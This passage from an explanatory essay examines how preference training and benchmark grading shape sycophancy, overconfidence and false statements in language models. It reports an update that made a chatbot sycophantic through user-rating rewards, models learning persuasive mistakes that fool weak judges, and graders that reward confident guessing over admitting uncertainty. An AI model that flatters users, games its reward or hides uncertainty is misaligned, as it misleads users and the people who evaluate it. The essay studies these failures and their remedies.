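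The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

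Before the release, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for sycophancy because, like the reward, it favours models that have learned to please them.

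This case is good evidence that approval can diverge from quality in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, gives no measurements, and calls its explanation an early assessment. The suspected reward came from ordinary users rather than paid annotators, a difference that Chandna and colleagues consider important. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how far standard RLHF does the same. OpenAI also says that the main reward signal had restrained sycophancy, so the balance between rewards mattered.

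### Overconfidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that it was less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers a single model from 2023 and only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it is weak evidence about how today's chatbots express confidence in words.

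Preference training can damage calibration even if the judge never prefers a wrong answer. Suppose that, for many questions about dates, a model's knowledge supports a 60% chance for one year and a 40% chance for another, and the model assigns those probabilities. Training then gives a reward of 1 for the correct year, so the likelier year earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the original odds of 1.5 to 1 by e², giving about 11 to 1.

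The trained model would therefore give the likelier year 92% of the time. Its accuracy would rise from 52% to 58%, but its probability of 92% would greatly overstate the chance that the likelier year is correct, which is still 60%. This kind of overconfidence comes from committing to one answer, and doesn't by itself show whether the judge missed mistakes.

### False answers from pretraining

Language models also produce plausible false statements before any preference training. Kalai and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining tends to cause such errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

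They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from all the plausible errors. Let *E* be the number of plausible errors and *V* the number of valid statements. We can use a language model to take this test by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The argument then runs as follows:

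1. Suppose the test-taker accepts a share *f* of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/*E*, so the model must write these errors with a total probability of at least *f*.
2. Suppose it rejects a share *m* of the valid statements. If the model is calibrated at this threshold, it writes statements from below the threshold with a total probability of about *m*.
3. Few of those low-probability statements can be valid, because there are only *V* valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/*E*. Nearly all the rest must be errors.
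4. Adding the two amounts gives an error rate of at least *f* + *m* − *V*/*E* − δ, where δ measures the miscalibration at the threshold. Since the test-taker's own error rate is (*f* + *m*)/2, the model's error rate is at least about *twice* that.

Birthdays are an example, because no pattern predicts them and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, one would expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of them. The share of facts seen once estimates how much the model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

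The argument doesn't cover every kind of false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to well-known books, or about systematic facts such as sums. Models make some of these errors for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues mention old language models that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't reliably produce "her mind" rather than "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is too far back. Models also copy falsehoods from their training text.

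Fluent false statements from a chatbot are therefore not enough to blame preference training. One has to compare the model before and after it.

The theorem also gives a reason not to treat every loss of calibration as damage. A pretrained model that is calibrated in this sense has to make such errors, so further training can remove them only by changing the distribution it learned. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also notes that models can avoid false statements by abstaining.

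### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame common evaluation methods. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Developers who want high scores on such tests therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

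Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a false statement. Some benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally accept a plausible but wrong answer.

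They propose to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions to each question. A correct answer then scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a date with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, and a model should abstain. The plate-reading contest used a mild version of such a rule, with a threshold of one third.

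This account and the competing idea that judges reward persuasion lead to different predictions. A grader with an answer key gives nothing for a wrong answer, however persuasive the argument, so training against it should produce confident guesses that are right as often as possible. A judge who can't check the answer also rewards convincing mistakes, so training should produce more convincing arguments whether or not accuracy improves. Wen and colleagues found the second pattern with the training reward and something closer to the first with the true reward.

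The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading is simple and sound. It is less certain how much of the false information in current chatbots this explains, because a survey of benchmarks doesn't measure how training on them affects a model.

### Preference training that makes answers more accurate

Kalai and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO have reduced some kinds of false statement, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later article in *Nature*, lists RLHF among the effective remedies, although the problem persists even in the most advanced models.

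This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' results, since TruthfulQA is also about misconceptions. The most likely explanation is a difference in data and models. Annotators can easily recognise and reject a well-known conspiracy theory, and a reward model can learn to do the same. Li and colleagues used human comparisons of general helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of the drop in truthfulness in their experiment happened before they used these comparisons.

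Developers who want accuracy can also have someone check the facts in two answers and mark the more accurate one as preferred. RLHF and DPO need no other change. The three-answer example then has the second judge's rewards, so concentrating on the highest-scoring answer improves accuracy. The method is only as good as the checking, which is easy for the date of a well-documented bridge but hard for a long argument about history.

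Verifiable rewards do not depend on a judge's opinion. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, accuracy rose only when the reward included tests. When no automatic check exists, a capable judge may provide some of the same benefit, as GPT-5.2 did in Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

But an automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. The training reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment was an automatic check with two easy tests, and it raised the false positive rate by 18 percentage points. The full set of tests gave much better results. Most verifiable rewards also share the weakness of right-or-wrong grading, since they give no credit for "I don't know". They can raise the share of correct answers and still make a model less likely to say that it can't answer.

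### How far the parallel with image models goes

The closest parallel with adversarial training is a scoring model that doesn't receive the input. Wen and colleagues' QuALITY reward models never received the passage, just as CycleGAN's discriminator never received the Flair scan. Neither could distinguish true outputs from false ones, and a mode-covering objective would not have changed that.

Training a model to commit to an answer can also hide uncertainty in both fields. In the ±1 example, the discriminator moved the outputs away from the posterior mean, so they no longer showed how much doubt remained. Similarly, a grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" can lead a language model to give a date where it would otherwise have hedged. Readers of the restored plate and of the chatbot's answer are then not warned that what they are reading is uncertain.

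A discriminator rejects a half-grey digit because no real plate has one. But people do write "I don't know" and "either 1903 or 1908", so a discriminator trained on careful human answers would accept such hedges. A language model instead loses them when its judge gives them low scores.

The parallel also fails because committing to one answer often makes a language model more accurate, whereas leaving the posterior mean always increases the expected squared error. Most factual answers are simply right or wrong, so it often helps to concentrate on the most likely one. This does harm when the most likely answer is a popular misconception, or when training on the judge's preferences has made a persuasive mistake the most likely answer.

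Adversarial training can turn an obvious blur into a convincing wrong digit, whereas a language model can already write convincing false answers before preference training. Preference training may make those answers more or less common, but it did not necessarily create them.
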